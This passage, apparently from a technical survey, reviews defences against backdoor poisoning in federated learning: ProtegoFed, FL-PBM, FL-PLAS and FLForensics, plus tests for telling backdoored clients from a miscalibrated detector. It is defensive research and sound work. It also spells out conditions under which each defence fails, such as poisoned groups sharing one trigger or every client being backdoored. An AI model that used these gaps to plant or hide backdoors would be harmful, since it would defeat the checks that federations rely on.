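ProtegoFed still needs the clean centres to form the largest cluster, because that is the cluster the server trusts. In one test, 60% of clients had mostly poisoned data, but they were split equally into two groups with different triggers and targets, so the centres of the other 40%, whose data was mostly clean, could form the largest cluster. The method found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the server's correction. If both poisoned groups had used the same trigger and target, their centres would probably have formed the largest cluster, and the clients would have kept the poison and discarded the clean data. *ProtegoFed* acknowledges that the method fails when poison dominates every client's data, but argues that so much poison would noticeably harm the model's ordinary performance.

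All the attacks in the main tests used the same fixed sentence as their target output. When one trigger led to four different outputs, the method found only 62% of the poisoned examples. Even without a defence, that backdoor had an attack success rate of only 0.75%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method finds effective backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code.

The method also needs a starting model without the backdoor. A model that has already learned it would make few errors on the poisoned examples, so their gradients would probably be too weak to stand out. If an audit flags all the clients halfway through training, they should clean their data with the original starting model and restart training from that model. Continuing from the current global model would also keep whatever that model has learned of the backdoor.

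A client's data is cleaned only if the client takes part honestly. In a test where up to 40% of clients were malicious and sent the centres of their poisoned examples, the honest clients still found more than 99% of the poison in their own data. But the malicious clients could still submit backdoored models, so the server also needed FreqFed to filter the updates.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, propose cleaning the data inside protected hardware on each client, where the owner can't alter the process. Their method, which is for images, splits each class into two groups and deletes the smaller one if the groups are very clearly separated. It then blurs the likely position of the trigger in the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones. This reduced the attack success rate by up to 95% on traffic signs. Because each client cleans its data without using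 other clients as a reference, the method should work at any share of backdoored clients, but Wehbi and colleagues tested it only with 30% malicious clients.

### Responding to hostile clients

A server can't ask hostile clients to clean their data. The simplest response is to discard all the submissions and keep the current global model. This requires no assumptions about the clients, but training makes no progress, and any backdoor already in the global model stays there. The server should also do this if only one or two clients pass, because any backdoored client among them would strongly influence the average. Repairing flagged updates, as FedSurrogate does, requires at least one trusted client to copy from.

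#### Averaging only some layers

FL-PLAS lets training continue without identifying which clients are backdoored. It divides the model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a class.

1. Each client trains the whole model on its own data and sends the server only the feature extractor.
2. The server averages the feature extractors and sends the result back.
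3. Each client combines the average with its own classifier, which never leaves the client, and continues training.

The design is based on an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored model on MNIST digits and then swapped their classifiers. The attack success rate was 100% with the backdoored classifier, regardless of the feature extractor. With the clean classifier, it was 10%, about the rate of guessing among ten classes.

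A backdoor can also spread through the feature extractor. When 90% of clients were malicious, the edge-case attack, which uses rare natural images, still succeeded 47% of the time in the clean clients' models. In a test on CIFAR-10, averaging 12 layers instead of 11 raised the attack success rate from 10.9% to 36.9% but improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

FL-PLAS assumes that the clients it protects have clean data. If an honest client trains on contaminated data, its classifier learns the backdoor, and keeping that classifier away from the server doesn't help. The clients also never get a complete shared model, so FL-PLAS may not suit a federation that wants to release one.

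#### Tracing the culprits later

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics for use after a poisoned model is deployed. It identifies which clients contributed to an error, starting from one input that the model misclassified because of the attack, such as an image with the trigger.

1. During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds.
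2. After someone finds a misclassified input $x$ with the wrong label $y$, the server calculates an influence score for each client $i$:

$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of saved rounds in which the client took part, $w_t$ is the global model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The score is positive if the client's updates pushed the model towards giving $x$ the wrong label.

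3. The server calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way for a random input with the label $y$. An honest client with many examples of class $y$ has high values of both scores, because its updates make that class more likely for any input. A malicious client has a high $s_i$ but a low $s'_i$.
4. The server clusters the clients by their two scores and treats clusters with a positive average $s_i$ as suspects. It flags a suspect cluster if its ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all suspect clusters combined.

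Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. FLForensics missed at most 12.5% of the malicious clients and flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. Without the second score, it flagged 11% to 13% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10. After tracing the attackers, the server can train a new model without them. In one test, this reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

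In the tests, 10% to 40% of clients were malicious. If every client was backdoored, the method might miss some of them, because it compares the suspect clusters with one another. Suppose two backdoored clusters of the same size each have an average $s_i$ of 10, but their average $s'_i$ values are 1 and 2. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ratio for both together is 0.15, so the server clears the second cluster, whose ratio is higher. If all the backdoored clients formed a single cluster, the server would flag them all.

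The server must be trustworthy and able to read individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The saved models and updates took up 15 GB for CIFAR-10. The method measures influence, not intent, so it might also find honest clients with contaminated data. The server's operator could then ask those clients which data sources they have in common.

### Is every client backdoored, or is the detector wrong?

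All these responses are harmful if the flags are false. Independent errors would almost never flag a whole round of clean clients, so when every client is flagged, the realistic explanations are that all of them are backdoored or that the same error affects them all, for instance because the server calibrated the detector for a different learning rate.

When every client is flagged, the flags alone can't show whether all the clients are backdoored or the detector is miscalibrated. Suppose all clients are backdoored in one round out of 1,000, and a working detector would catch them all. Suppose also that in one round out of 100, a miscalibrated detector flags every client although all are clean. Then only about one in eleven (9%) of the rounds in which every client is flagged would involve backdoored clients.

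The server can update these odds by training a control model on data it trusts, with the clients' settings, and running the detector on it. Suppose a working detector flags such a clean control 5% of the time, and the miscalibrated one flags it 95% of the time. If the control passes, the odds that the clients are backdoored rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the probability from 9% to 66%. A second, independent pass raises it to 97%. The server should also plant a backdoor in another control to check that the detector catches it.

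Controls are less useful if the clients' data differ greatly from the server's, because the detector may work on the controls and still misjudge the clients. The auditor then needs evidence from the clients' own models and data.

| Test | Expected result if the clients are backdoored | Expected result if the detector is miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector on clean control models | It flags few of them | It flags most of them, if they resemble the clients' models |
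| Try a suspected trigger on the clients' models and on a clean starting model | It changes the clients' answers much more | It has little effect, or a similar effect on both |
| Search the clients' data for the suspected trigger | It often occurs with the suspected target | It is missing, or occurs with ordinary answers |
| Retrain one client without the suspected examples | The flag and the trigger's effect disappear | The flag remains |

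Retraining without the examples that contain the suspected trigger gives the strongest evidence, because it changes only the suspected cause. The client should also retrain after removing the same number of random examples, since a smaller dataset could itself change the detector's result. The client must be honest, because a hostile one could submit a clean model for the test. The test also requires a suspected trigger, which a trigger search might supply but a classifier that takes weights as input usually doesn't.

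An error that a user reports after the model's release can also serve as evidence. Jia and colleagues adapted FLForensics to check whether an attack caused such an error. If $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are similar in every suspect cluster, the error is probably ordinary. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 errors caused by attacks and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

Once the auditor has good evidence of a backdoor, the saved global models can help find its cause. If the suspected trigger already works on the first model the server sent out, the clients inherited the backdoor. If it works only on later models, the auditor can look for the round in which the trigger first worked and examine the clients that took part. A trigger that occurs in many clients' data suggests a contaminated source, especially if those clients got the affected examples from the same place.
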